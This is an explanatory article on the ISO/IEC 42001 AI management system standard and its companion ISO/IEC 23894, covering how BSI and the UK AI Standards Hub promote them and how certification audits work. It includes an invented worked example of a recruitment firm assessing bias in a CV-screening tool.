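# The UK AI Standards Hub, BSI and the ISO/IEC 42001 standard for managing AI

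## What ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. This international standard sets requirements for an artificial intelligence management system (AIMS), meaning the policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to govern the AI it develops, provides or uses. Organisations of any size can adopt it, including those that only use other companies' AI products, and they can pay an outside auditor to certify that they meet the requirements. ISO and IEC also published ISO/IEC 23894 in February 2023. It gives guidance on managing AI risks, and organisations cannot be certified against it. The British Standards Institution (BSI) publishes both standards in the UK. The AI Standards Hub, a partnership of the Alan Turing Institute, BSI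 and the National Physical Laboratory, explains AI standards to the public.

### Who writes the standards and who checks compliance

Gavin Jones, who manages the development of AI standards at BSI, told Martin Cooper of BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, that a standard is "an agreed way of doing something". National standards bodies take part in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. The UK government has appointed BSI as the UK's national standards body. BSI's own AI committee, ART/1, settles a UK position by consensus and takes it to SC 42. ART/1 has around 150 experts from government, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and more than 40 small and medium-sized companies, among others. Seventeen of them joined more than 80 experts from other countries in the working group that wrote ISO/IEC 42001. Some of the companies that the standard would govern therefore helped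 shape the UK's contribution to it.

Thirty-eight countries participate in the international committee and another 23 observe. The experts can take nine months or more to write a draft. Anyone may then comment for two months, and a ballot on the revised text takes another two. BSI published the UK edition on 18 December 2023 as BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023. The catalogue entry, BSI's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2023), lists it as identical to the international text. The European standards body CEN approved the same text as a European standard in March 2026. Its members, including the UK, had until September 2026 to adopt it nationally.

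A management system is the set of arrangements an organisation uses to set policies and objectives and run the processes to achieve them. Many firms already have one for quality, under ISO 9001, or for information security, under ISO/IEC 27001. ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause numbers and much of its wording with these standards. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability in applications that use language models, calls it a sibling of ISO/IEC 27001 under a common template. A firm with an information security system can keep its existing routines for internal audit and document control and add the parts specific to AI.

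Audits are carried out by firms called certification bodies, not by ISO or IEC. A certification body examines an organisation's management system and issues a certificate if it meets the standard. Accreditation is an official check that the certification body itself is competent and impartial. In the UK, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) carries out this check. The certification bodies it may accredit include BSI, which sells certification as well as publishing the standard.

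### Clauses 4 to 10

ISO/IEC 42001, cited here as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), uses the word "shall" wherever an organisation must do something. These requirements fill about a dozen pages, in clauses 4 to 10. They follow the plan-do-check-act cycle, as Dhiman (2026) points out in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*. Clauses 4 to 7 cover planning and preparation, clause 8 covers carrying out the plans, clause 9 covers checking the results, and clause 10 covers acting on what the checks find. ISO/IEC state in the introduction that the order of the requirements does not reflect their importance or the order in which to carry them out.

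Clause 4, on context, requires the organisation to identify the issues that affect its AI, such as law, regulators' guidance, contracts and competition. The organisation also works out its role towards each AI system, for instance as a developer, provider or customer, because the role can affect which requirements and controls apply. It lists the interested parties, decides which of their requirements the AIMS will address, and chooses and documents the scope of the AIMS. Under the standard's definitions, an "organisation" can be one part of a larger company, so an AIMS may cover only a single division.

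Clause 5 covers leadership. Top management must issue an AI policy that commits to meeting applicable requirements and to continually improving the AIMS, provide the resources, and assign responsibility for conformity and for reporting on performance. Clause 6, on planning, contains most of the requirements specific to AI: the risk assessment, the risk treatment and the impact assessment. It also covers objectives and the planning of changes. Clause 7, on support, covers resources, competence, awareness, communication and documents.

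Risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment are headings in both clause 6 and clause 8 (operation). The organisation designs these processes under clause 6 and carries them out under clause 8. Clause 9 (evaluation) requires it to monitor and measure, audit itself and hold management reviews. Clause 10 (improvement) requires it to correct nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement, by removing their cause so that they do not recur.

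All of this concerns the organisation and its processes. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a paper on AI in physical systems such as robotaxis, contrasts this with evaluating the AI system itself, noting that the standard prescribes no technical architecture and assigns no security levels to components.

### Risk assessment, treatment and impact assessment

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which may be good or bad. This is broader than the everyday meaning, and broader than the definition in some safety standards, which count only possible harm. A note to clause 6 allows an organisation to use the definition usual in its sector.

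The organisation first sets risk criteria, its own rules for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then identifies risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives. For each risk, it assesses the consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies, and, "where applicable", the realistic likelihood. It uses these to determine a level of risk, compares that level with its criteria and ranks the risks for treatment. Repeated assessments must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", and the organisation must keep records of the process.

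The standard sets no number of risk levels, no formula for combining likelihood with consequence and no threshold above which a risk becomes unacceptable. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes its own scoring method, lists this as a gap, along with the lack of any technical taxonomy of AI failures. Dhiman treats it as a design choice, in which the standard governs how an organisation runs its processes and leaves context, contracts or the law to define "high" or "unacceptable" risk. Both descriptions seem right. The openness lets a hospital and a games studio use the same text, but it also lets two firms score the same tool differently and both conform. The requirement for comparable results limits such differences only within a single organisation.

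The next step is risk treatment, in which the organisation chooses how to deal with each risk and determines the controls it needs. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a policy, a test or a human check, though according to a note to the definition, controls may not always have the intended effect. The organisation must compare these controls with the reference list in Annex A to check that it has left out nothing necessary, and it may add controls of its own. It then writes a treatment plan, and the designated management must approve both the plan and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after treatment.

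The organisation records these choices in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it applies or leaves out, with reasons. It may exclude a control because its risk assessment shows no need for it, or because no applicable external requirement calls for it. An organisation can therefore depart from the Annex A checklist if it explains why, so the statement of applicability is probably the most informative document in an AIMS.

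The AI system impact assessment is a documented study of how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse may affect individuals, groups and society, given the technical and social setting where the system runs. The organisation must take the results into account in its risk assessment, and it decides whether to share them with anyone outside. Clause 6.1.4, which requires the assessment, does not limit it to systems with high potential impact, although Dhiman describes it that way. ISO/IEC 42005, a companion standard from 2025, explains in more detail how to carry out an impact assessment.

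### What the four annexes contain

Annexes A and B are "normative", or part of the standard proper, while annexes C and D are "informative", or background. Annex A specifies 38 controls under nine control objectives, by Dhiman's count. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) matched its AI risk framework against the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 in a table that identifies the controls by their Annex B numbers, which run parallel to those in Annex A. That table also contains 38 distinct controls, as follows.

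| Group | What the controls cover | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 | AI policy, its fit with other policies, its review | 3 |
| A.3 | Roles and responsibilities, reporting of concerns | 2 |
| A.4 | Records of resources: data, tools, computing, people | 5 |
| A.5 | Impact assessment: process, records, effects on individuals and on society | 4 |
| A.6 | Life cycle: development objectives and processes, specification, design records, testing, deployment, monitoring, technical documents, event logs | 9 |
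| A.7 | Data: management, acquisition, quality, provenance, preparation | 5 |
| A.8 | Information for users, external reporting, communication of incidents, information for other parties | 4 |
| A.9 | Responsible use: processes, objectives, intended use | 3 |
| A.10 | Division of responsibilities, suppliers, customers | 3 |

Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control. At 25 pages, it is about twice as long as the requirements. An organisation must consider this guidance when it implements the controls it has chosen. Annex C lists objectives that an organisation may have for its AI and common sources of risk, such as model drift (a model's performance worsening as the world becomes less like its training data) and lack of explainability. Annex D discusses using an AIMS in different sectors.

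### How ISO/IEC 23894 fills in the risk process

Clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have a risk process with certain properties, but gives little guidance on how to build one. ISO and IEC deliberately left this out, writing in the introduction that the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and that organisations can combine accepted frameworks, other standards and their own experience. A note in clause 6 refers to ISO/IEC 23894 for risk management, but notes in such standards are not binding, so a firm may use NIST's framework or its own method and still conform.

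ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, whose 2018 edition applies to any kind of organisation and any kind of risk. The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), reproduces the international text unchanged. It keeps the clause structure of ISO 31000: principles, then a framework for building risk management into the organisation, then the risk management process. Under each heading, it either states that the general guidance applies or adds guidance specific to AI. Three of the eight principles in ISO 31000 carry over without additions, as do the clauses on integration, allocating resources, implementation and evaluation. Readers therefore need ISO 31000 as well.

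The additions are of uneven weight. Some are general advice, for example that top management should consider issuing statements about its commitment to AI risk management. Others would change what a firm does:

- The organisation should keep an inventory of where it develops or uses AI, and include it in the risk process.
- Where an AI system replaces an older one, the organisation can compare the risks of the two, instead of judging the new system alone.
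- Staff may lose expertise as AI supports more of their decisions, and ready-made AI libraries allow people to build systems that they do not fully understand.
- A system that goes on learning after deployment can affect the organisation's ability to meet its contracts, so the organisation should consider the scope of those contracts carefully.
- The people whom a system affects may be more numerous than the organisation first foresaw, and may include outsiders whom it had not considered.

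Under the process in clause 6 of ISO/IEC 23894, the organisation consults the people concerned, sets the scope and the risk criteria, identifies, analyses and evaluates the risks, treats them, monitors the outcome and records it. The standard puts particular emphasis on doing this for each AI project and passing the lessons to higher levels of the organisation. To identify risks, a firm can work from the lists of common objectives for AI in Annex A and common sources of risk in Annex B. *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, an explainer from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), also describes this method. Annex C of the standard gives an example of how the stages of risk management map onto the life cycle of an AI system.

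Organisations cannot be certified to ISO/IEC 23894 because it recommends what they "should" do and sets no requirements for an auditor to test them against. ISO/IEC 42001 defines conformity as fulfilling a requirement. An auditor can examine a risk process that a firm has built using ISO/IEC 23894, but only against clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001. Both standards take their basic AI vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989, so terms such as "AI system" mean the same in each.

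Even read together, the two standards leave the reader to work out a good deal. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed more than 40 laws, standards and frameworks on AI and found that they commonly set detailed structural requirements for risk assessment but give too little operational guidance on carrying it out. The review's list of documents includes ISO/IEC 42005 but not ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO/IEC 23894, though the description fits these two fairly well.

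### A worked example: a recruitment firm

In this invented example, a UK recruitment firm that receives 12,000 CVs a year buys a tool to read them and shortlist applicants. Under clause 4 of ISO/IEC 42001, the firm records that it is a customer of the tool's supplier and a user of the tool. It also sets the scope of its AI management system as "screening of applicants for client vacancies". Its AI policy commits it to treating applicants fairly.

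The impact assessment starts with one month of past applications. The tool shortlisted 36 of the 200 applicants with a career break of a year or more (18%) and 240 of the 800 others (30%), a ratio of 0.6 between the two rates. Other differences between the groups may explain the gap, so recruiters reread the 164 rejected CVs with career breaks and judge 24 of them good enough for an interview. The firm also notes that a recruiter in a hurry could treat the tool's ranking as final, which is a foreseeable misuse. It adds "the tool rejects suitable applicants because of a career break" to its risk register and notes that women are likely to bear most of the harm.

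The firm scores the risk by rating likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiplying them. It accepts scores up to 6. Scores from 7 to 12 need a director's signature and a measure to monitor, and the firm must reduce any score above 12 before it uses the tool again. The firm chose this scale itself, because the standard does not set one. It rates both likelihood and consequence at 4, which gives 16, so it has to act. A competitor with the same tool might rate the likelihood at 2 and the consequence at 3, which gives 6, and do nothing. Clause 6 would not rule out that score if the competitor had applied its own criteria consistently and kept its records. A low score would not settle either firm's legal position. In the UK edition of ISO/IEC 23894, BSI (2024) warns that compliance with a British Standard does not give immunity from legal obligations.

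The firm now chooses its controls and compares them with Annex A. An extract from its statement of applicability might read:

| Control | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A.5.4 Impact on individuals and groups | Apply | Applicants can lose interviews; the firm repeats the study each year |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Apply | The tool's behaviour can change after an update |
| A.9.2 Processes for responsible use | Apply | A recruiter rereads every rejected CV with a career break |
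| A.10.3 Suppliers | Apply | The contract obliges the supplier to announce updates 30 days ahead |
| The firm's own control: remove employment dates before screening | Apply | Annex A has nothing this specific |
| A.6.2.3 Records of design and development | Leave out | The firm designs no AI |
| A.7.6 Data preparation | Leave out | The supplier trains the tool, and the firm provides no training data |

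The rereading takes the most work, at about 38 CVs a week if the old rejection rate holds. With the controls in place, the firm lowers its likelihood estimate from 4 to 2. It leaves the consequence at 4, because an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects and the recruiter also misses loses as much as before. This gives a residual score of 8. A director signs the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk.

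A score of 8 also requires a measure, so each month the firm calculates the ratio of the two shortlisting rates from the tool's output, before any recruiter intervenes. Its objective is to keep the ratio at 0.8 or above, a threshold it also chose itself. In the fourth month the tool shortlists 45 of 200 applicants with career breaks (22.5%) and 240 of 800 others (30%), a ratio of 0.75. The firm investigates and finds that the supplier updated the tool without notice and that its own staff had no routine for checking the version number. It suspends the tool, raises the breach of contract with the supplier and adds a version check to the weekly routine. It then scores the risk again, because its estimate of likelihood assumed that the supplier would give notice of updates.

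## How the AI Standards Hub and BSI explain and promote the standards

The recruitment firm in the example would first have to learn that ISO/IEC 42001 exists and what it requires. A UK firm can find out from the AI Standards Hub, which has government support, or from BSI, which is a partner in the Hub and sells the standard.

### The Hub's origin and work

The Hub started as a pilot under the National AI Strategy, the UK government's ten-year plan for AI. According to AIhub's news item *AI Standards Hub* (January 2022), the Alan Turing Institute would run the pilot with support from BSI and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. The pilot's four aims all concerned the development of standards, though the government also wanted the Hub to help organisations meet them.

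The Hub opened on 12 October 2022 with an event that drew 1,024 people, 916 of them online. The pilot ran until March 2023. *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023) puts the government's seed funding at about £1.3 million. This came from what is now the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the three partners also contributed in kind.

The AI Standards Hub divides its work into four "pillars". The first is an observatory, whose main part is a searchable database of AI standards that various bodies have published or are still writing. The second is community work, such as workshops and online forums. The third is training in how committees write standards and how to use them. The fourth is research, including surveys of existing standards and the gaps between them. By the end of the pilot, the Hub had 346 standards in its database, seven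 e-learning modules and two research reports.

### What the Hub offers on the two standards

The AI Standards Hub has little material on ISO/IEC 23894. It has a discussion thread where readers can comment on the standard. It also compiled the standard's entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which describes the scope in three sentences and refers readers to the Hub's database.

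The Hub did more on ISO/IEC 42001, and started a year before the standard was published. BSI and UKAS held a workshop for certification bodies in December 2022, while the draft was open for public comment. McGarr, who works for BSI, explains in *Pioneering new certification body engagement with ISO/IEC 42001*, a post on the Hub's website, that this was unusual because certification bodies normally build a scheme for a standard only once many organisations use it and customers have come to expect certificates. The certification bodies went through the draft at the workshop, and many asked what particular terms meant. The comments they resolved went to BSI's AI committee. McGarr writes that the workshop also aimed to increase the certification bodies' "understanding of the importance of the standard". BSI therefore used the workshop both to collect technical comments and to prepare the market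 for certificates.

For firms new to the subject, the Hub has a post by Nathan Parker, BSI's AI programme manager. Parker, in *ISO/IEC 42001*, calls the standard "your starting point with AI implementation" and recommends it to organisations of every size and sector. Parker gives three reasons to use it:

- It ties a firm's vocabulary to the definitions in ISO/IEC 22989.
- It provides a road map for building a consistent framework around the firm's AI projects.
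- It encourages the firm to define where it uses AI and to assess the risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Parker adds that firms following the standard can show how they are dealing with concerns such as fairness, automated decisions, explainability and human oversight.

The first and third reasons fit the text of the standard reasonably well. "Road map" seems generous for a standard that sets neither an order of work nor a method for scoring risks. ISO/IEC 23894 would help with the risks, but Parker does not mention it. For further help, Parker refers readers only to BSI material: a recording of its launch event, an executive briefing and a white paper. The briefing covers how an organisation might implement the standard and where it may run into trouble. The white paper, for firms that already use ISO 9001, compares the two standards and discusses running them together.

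### BSI's own promotion

BSI announced the UK launch of ISO/IEC 42001 on 16 January 2024, about a month after publishing the text. Its press release, *First-in-kind global guidance to support responsible AI management published* (2024), presented the standard as an answer to public demand. BSI had polled 10,000 adults in nine countries, and 61% of them (62% in the UK) wanted international guidelines for the safe use of AI.

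The poll is weak support for this standard. People who want international guidelines on AI may have in mind laws, bans or safety tests, and few of them can have been thinking of a voluntary standard for internal management. BSI makes the poll seem more relevant than it is by repeatedly calling ISO/IEC 42001 "guidance" or "guidelines" in the press release, although the standard's core is a set of requirements for auditors to check. Scott Steedman, then BSI's director general for standards, made a better argument in the same release, which was that UK organisations were already using AI widely without an established regulatory framework.

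BSI also held a launch webinar, *What is BS ISO/IEC 42001?* (2024), promising "first impressions" of the standard from different organisations. Milan Patel of Microsoft, who chaired BSI's AI committee, introduced it. The other speakers were a standards manager from Amazon Web Services; the chief technology officer of Dragonfly, who led international projects on AI standards; and the heads of two small AI safety firms, one of which sells services in AI impact and risk. They were well qualified to explain the text, but several had helped to develop AI standards and at least one had a business interest in AI governance. None of the five talks on the agenda was billed as a critical view or an ordinary customer's experience.

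In the October 2024 BSI webinar *Prepare for ISO 42001*, Moshayedi (2024) covered preparation steps and common pitfalls, and said that the standard applies to anything from logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to generative AI. BSI also reaches small firms through BridgeAI, a programme of the government's innovation agency, Innovate UK. BSI describes its role as giving "standards-centric support" to firms in construction, transport, agriculture and the creative industries.

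BSI's sales material claims more for the standard than the explanatory material does. In its shop, BSI tells buyers that the standard can speed up AI development and reduce its cost, because a firm need not design its own framework. This is plausible for a firm that would otherwise have built one, but an AIMS is an extra cost for a firm that would have done nothing. BSI gives no figures, even though it repeated the claims for the 2026 edition, when it could have asked customers for evidence. In a certification brochure, BSI (2025) tells firms that a certificate signals that they adhere to "the highest standards of ethical and responsible AI use". This is hard to reconcile with a standard that lets each organisation decide which risks are acceptable.

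### What is free and what is sold

The Hub's database, posts and event recordings are free to use. BSI also offers free introductory material, including *How can standards help you build a responsible AI Ecosystem*, an infographic on its AI standards, and answers to common questions on its page *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence (AI) training courses*. The forms on BSI's pages ask for details such as job title, employer and industry, so the material also helps BSI find potential customers.

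BSI sells the standards, including *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Guidance on risk management*, the UK edition of ISO/IEC 23894, and training on them. In a brochure, BSI (2024) listed nine courses around ISO/IEC 42001, from a 30-minute introduction for all staff to five-day courses for people who lead audits or implementation. It listed only two on ISO/IEC 23894, both online, lasting 30 and 90 minutes. Auditors can take BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence (AI) Internal Auditor Training Course* or the higher-level *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence (AI) Lead Auditor Training Course*, which BSI has since cut from five days to four.

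| Product | Seller | List price |
|---|---|---|
| BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | BSI | £208 |
| BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 | BSI | £322 |
| BS ISO/IEC 23894 | BSI | £244 |
| Internal auditor course, two days (October 2025) | BSI | £1,565 + VAT |
| Lead auditor course, four days (June 2026) | BSI | £2,585 + VAT |

For each standard, BSI's shop also shows a second price of exactly half, without a label. This is probably the rate for BSI members.

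The 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 42001 has the same content as the 2023 edition, and BSI offers a refund to anyone who already owns the older one and buys the newer by mistake. The 2026 edition costs £322, which is £114 (55%) more, and in November 2026 BSI recommended it to organisations operating in or with the UK. A firm that buys it together with ISO/IEC 23894 pays £566 at list price, and still needs ISO 31000 to follow the second document. People who take the lead auditor course only get ISO/IEC 42001 on loan during the course. These sums are small for a large company, but £322 is a real obstacle for a small firm that only wants to see whether the standard is relevant to it, and the free material does not replace the text.

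### The evaluation of the pilot

Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco of Oxford Information Labs, a consultancy, evaluated the Hub's pilot for DSIT and reported in July 2023. They used 29 replies to a user survey (3.34% of the Hub's 869 accounts), 16 interviews, a questionnaire to DSIT and the three partners, and the partners' own monitoring reports. DSIT, the Hub's main funder, ran the survey and the interviews, so it collected much of the evidence used to judge its own spending.

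The figure most favourable to the Hub's central purpose is that "nearly 70%" of respondents agreed that it was helping the UK AI community to influence and engage with standards. This was 17 of the 25 people who answered the question, or 68%. They replied on a scale from 1 to 10, and Taylor and colleagues counted every score of 6 or more as positive and called these respondents "promoters". In the net promoter score, a common measure of customer satisfaction, only people who give a 9 or 10 are called promoters.

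Some of the other figures are less reliable. The evaluators report that 82.4% of respondents found the Hub a good place to collaborate. With at most 29 replies, that must be 14 out of 17. They also give two different results, 67% and 56%, for the same statement about the UK's international voice in developing standards. The questionnaire had similar statements about market behaviour and policy, so one result probably belongs to one of those. The executive summary includes only the 67% figure.

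Taylor and colleagues warn that small changes in such a sample produce large swings in the percentages, and that people who had lost interest in the Hub were less likely to reply. Even so, their verdict of "an extremely successful pilot" is stronger than this evidence supports. The records of activity are stronger evidence. For example, users made over 6,000 searches of the database, and a forum for regulators grew from 21 participants to 71, drawn from 25 regulatory bodies.

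The criticisms are probably the most useful part of the evaluation, because people had little reason to invent them. Users wanted practical guidance on applying standards, material for non-specialists and content for particular sectors. The partners saw more interest around London than elsewhere and limited involvement from civil society, and they found it difficult to turn discussions into joint work. They also said they couldn't set long-term goals because the pilot lasted six months and had no certain funding after it. DSIT wanted the Hub to find other sources of income, while the partners hoped DSIT would keep contributing. The evaluators recommended spending the next six months on a funding plan.

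The evaluation cannot show whether the Hub led anyone to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which came out five months later. ISO/IEC 23894 came out only in the month the survey began. The questions dealt mainly with awareness, satisfaction and collaboration, and most interviewees said they could not judge the Hub's effect on the adoption of standards.

### BSI's place in the Hub

BSI, a publicly supported body that explains standards to firms, also has a stake in what they buy afterwards. In Parker's post, a BSI employee recommends that firms start with a standard BSI sells, and every source of further help that Parker names is BSI's. A firm may then pay BSI for the text, for training and eventually for an audit. BSI also used one of its own webinars to present findings from research it had done for the Hub, alongside news of a pilot for certification to the AI management standard.

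However, BSI is the national standards body, and it is hard to see how a UK hub for AI standards could work without it. Parker's BSI job title appears on the post, so readers can see where the advice comes from, and the post does not mention certification. Other certification bodies, which compete with BSI for audits, got an early look at the draft at the December 2022 workshop. The Hub also covers standards that BSI did not write. AI Standards Hub's *Events* include a consultation on a draft from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, about securing AI.

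The limited usage data does not settle the matter. During the pilot, visitors clicked through from the Hub to BSI's website 793 times, but those links led to draft standards open for comment, not to the shop. Taylor and colleagues record a suggestion that the Hub commit to "commercial neutrality", but neither the survey nor the interviews included a question about it. The objection seems fair about Parker's post but much weaker against the Hub as a whole. It would largely be met if the post also gave the standard's price, mentioned the free AI risk framework from the US institute NIST, and noted that firms other than BSI offer training and audits.

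How the Hub is funded could make the problem worse. Taylor and colleagues advised it to rely less on government money, but warned that charging users might require it to change its strategy to suit them. The same would presumably apply if the Hub depended more on a partner that sells products.

### The Hub in 2026

The AI Standards Hub has continued past its pilot and now runs an annual conference, the Global Summit. It held the first in London in March 2025. It worked with partners including the OECD and the UN human rights office on the second, in Glasgow on 16 and 17 March 2026. Speakers came from ISO, IEC, ETSI and the European committee on AI standards. People could attend in person only by invitation, but the Hub streamed the sessions and put recordings online.

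The summit's subject had moved from writing standards towards checking AI against them. Jacob Pratt of Partnership on AI, a non-profit that co-hosted the event, reported that demand for independent checks of AI was low. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reports that 52% of attendees at a workshop there named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field. Asked what would raise demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation, the most popular answer. People who attend a workshop on AI assurance don't represent business as a whole, but many of them would gain from higher demand, so their view that it is low deserves some weight. Pratt also noted that ISO's guidance for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, was still in early planning.

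The partnership is changing. The Hub's website now lists UKAS, which accredits certification bodies, among the organisations behind the Hub, although the Hub still defines itself as a partnership of three. A UKAS manager also joined the partners in opening the Glasgow summit. In January 2026 NPL announced that it would lead a new government-backed Centre for AI Measurement, which will help firms develop technical tools for checking AI.

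The Turing's future role is the least certain. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds research, reviewed the institute in 2026. In its announcement, *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, UKRI praised the Turing's science but reported that its strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The review panel wanted a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. The announcement does not mention the Hub, so any effect on it can only be inferred. Explaining management standards to recruitment firms and software companies does not fit easily within such a mission, and the Turing has coordinated the Hub's other partners. Florian Ostmann, who led the Hub's work at the Turing, has already moved to the London School of Economics, though other Turing staff were still working on the Hub in March 2026.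 UKRI gave the institute until September 2026 to develop a plan, which independent assessors would then review.

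## How BSI certifies organisations and what a certificate shows

Suppose the recruitment firm in the earlier example wants to show clients that it manages its screening tool properly, and asks BSI to certify its AI management system. As an accredited certification body, BSI must follow two sets of rules. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to all certification of management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) describes as a supplement to it, adds requirements for AI. India's accreditation body, NABCB, lists both standards clause by clause in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist it uses to assess certification bodies.

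### The audit, step by step

BSI first offers an optional pre-certification assessment. According to BSI's *AI management system certification* (2025), this is an informal review in which BSI points out gaps in the firm's management system and explains what kind of evidence auditors will accept.

In its formal application, the firm states the scope it wants BSI to certify, the processes it outsources and any consultancy it has received. BSI uses this to choose the auditors and calculate the length of the audit, for which ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex. BSI must also ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI. This limits a firm's freedom to have only its best-run department certified, although BSI still has to judge what counts as significant.

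The audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors study documents such as the AI policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability. They judge whether the firm is ready for stage 2, and they report any concerns that could become nonconformities. The firm then has time to deal with these.

In stage 2 the auditors check whether the firm does what its documents describe. They interview staff, observe work and inspect records. At the recruitment firm, they might pick a dozen rejected CVs with career breaks and ask for evidence that a recruiter reread each one. They might also ask for the monthly shortlisting ratios. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the auditors must check whether the firm is achieving its own objectives, so if the ratio were 0.75 against a target of 0.8, they would ask what the firm did next. However, they could not insist on a target of 0.9 under ISO/IEC 42001.

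Auditors see only a sample of the evidence and must state this in their report. A client can also ask to keep source code or raw data confidential. BSI must then decide whether it can audit the system adequately without seeing them, and postpone the audit if it cannot. A certificate therefore does not prove that anyone outside the company has looked at the code or the training data.

The auditors must tie each nonconformity to a specific requirement and to evidence. They may not suggest its cause or a remedy, so the firm has to work out both itself. Before BSI can issue a certificate, it must verify that the firm has corrected any major nonconformity, meaning one that undermines the system's ability to achieve its purpose. If BSI cannot verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, BSI only needs to accept the firm's plan to correct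 it. People who took no part in the audit make the final decision on certification.

A certificate normally lasts three years. BSI carries out a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a full recertification audit in the third. Surveillance audits are usually narrower, but always cover internal audits, complaints, changes to the system and the firm's public use of its certificate. BSI must suspend the certificate if the firm seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses these audits.

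A supplier could replace the model behind a screening tool several times between yearly audits. The auditors would depend on the firm's own monitoring to find out.

### What the auditors must know

NABCB lists what ISO/IEC 42006 requires of each auditor:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work with AI
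- at least 24 hours of training that covers auditing AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three full management system audits, within the past five years

One year of AI work is not much experience for someone who may have to question a machine learning team. The rules partly make up for this by requiring the audit team as a whole to know about machine learning methods, bias, data quality and impact assessment, among other subjects. The team must also know ISO/IEC 23894, although the firms it audits do not have to follow that standard. Certification bodies cannot outsource these audits.

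Audit team leaders normally need experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until 2027, they can substitute three information security audits under ISO/IEC 27001. The exception is understandable because someone has to lead the first audits in a new field, but some early certificates will follow audits led by people with little experience of auditing AI management.

Training is a wider problem. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) draws on research with the Alan Turing Institute into the skills of AI auditors. The research found that auditors need to evaluate a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance, and that their employers relied on in-house training because few courses were practically useful. The government also noted that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued certificates of competence in AI assurance. That changed on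 18 August 2026, when UKAS accredited PECB (2026) to certify individuals as lead auditors and lead implementers for ISO/IEC 42001.

### Impartiality and BSI's other services

BSI offers the standard, training, pre-certification assessment and certification on one web page. The rules do not forbid this combination, but they restrict what BSI can do for a firm it certifies. It cannot give such a firm consultancy on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it cannot carry out the firm's internal audits under any name. If a consultancy with ties to BSI has advised the firm, the usual safeguard is for BSI to wait two years before certifying it.

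BSI's public courses fit the rules in ISO/IEC 42006 fairly easily. The standard allows a certification body's staff to teach courses open to anyone, as long as the staff give only generic, publicly available information. This permission does not cover courses for a single client.

The pre-certification assessment is closer to what the rules prohibit. ISO/IEC 42006 permits work before an audit only if its sole purpose is to determine the scope and the client's readiness. The rules prohibit advice specific to one company and any activity that takes the form of an audit. In its brochure, BSI says the assessment is meant to establish "scope, readiness, and capability", which is almost the same as the permitted purpose. But it also describes the assessment as "advisory" and promises to highlight weaknesses and areas for improvement.

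BSI has a reasonable defence. Telling a firm that it has no record of supplier updates is different from telling it how to keep one, and auditors may point out opportunities for improvement even during the real audit. If assessors keep to that distinction, the service can probably comply, although "advisory" is a badly chosen word for it. Outsiders can't check whether assessors do so, because they never hear the conversations. UKAS presumably found BSI's arrangements acceptable when it accredited the company, but it announced only the result.

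A more basic conflict of interest is that clients of BSI and its competitors pay for their own audits and can choose another certification body next time. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to examine their sources of income and show that financial pressure does not affect their decisions. Having people other than the auditors make the certification decision also helps, but neither measure removes the incentive to keep a customer.

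### UKAS's pilot and the claim to be first

UKAS began a pilot in 2024 to develop accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. Its *Pilot accreditation update* reports that UKAS had received eight applications for the first phase and planned to start assessments that autumn. ISO/IEC 42006 was still in development, and UKAS also had to decide what its own assessors needed to know.

A second call for applicants closed on 30 June 2025. UKAS's *Second call for expression of interest* required certification bodies to state how many non-accredited certificates they had already issued. Certification bodies can sell certificates without accreditation, and UKAS evidently expected that some had.

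By September 2025, seven certification bodies were close to completing the UKAS accreditation process: Alcumus ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TÜV UK. Another twelve were working through their applications. UKAS assessors were also observing audits in the UK, the US, China and India.

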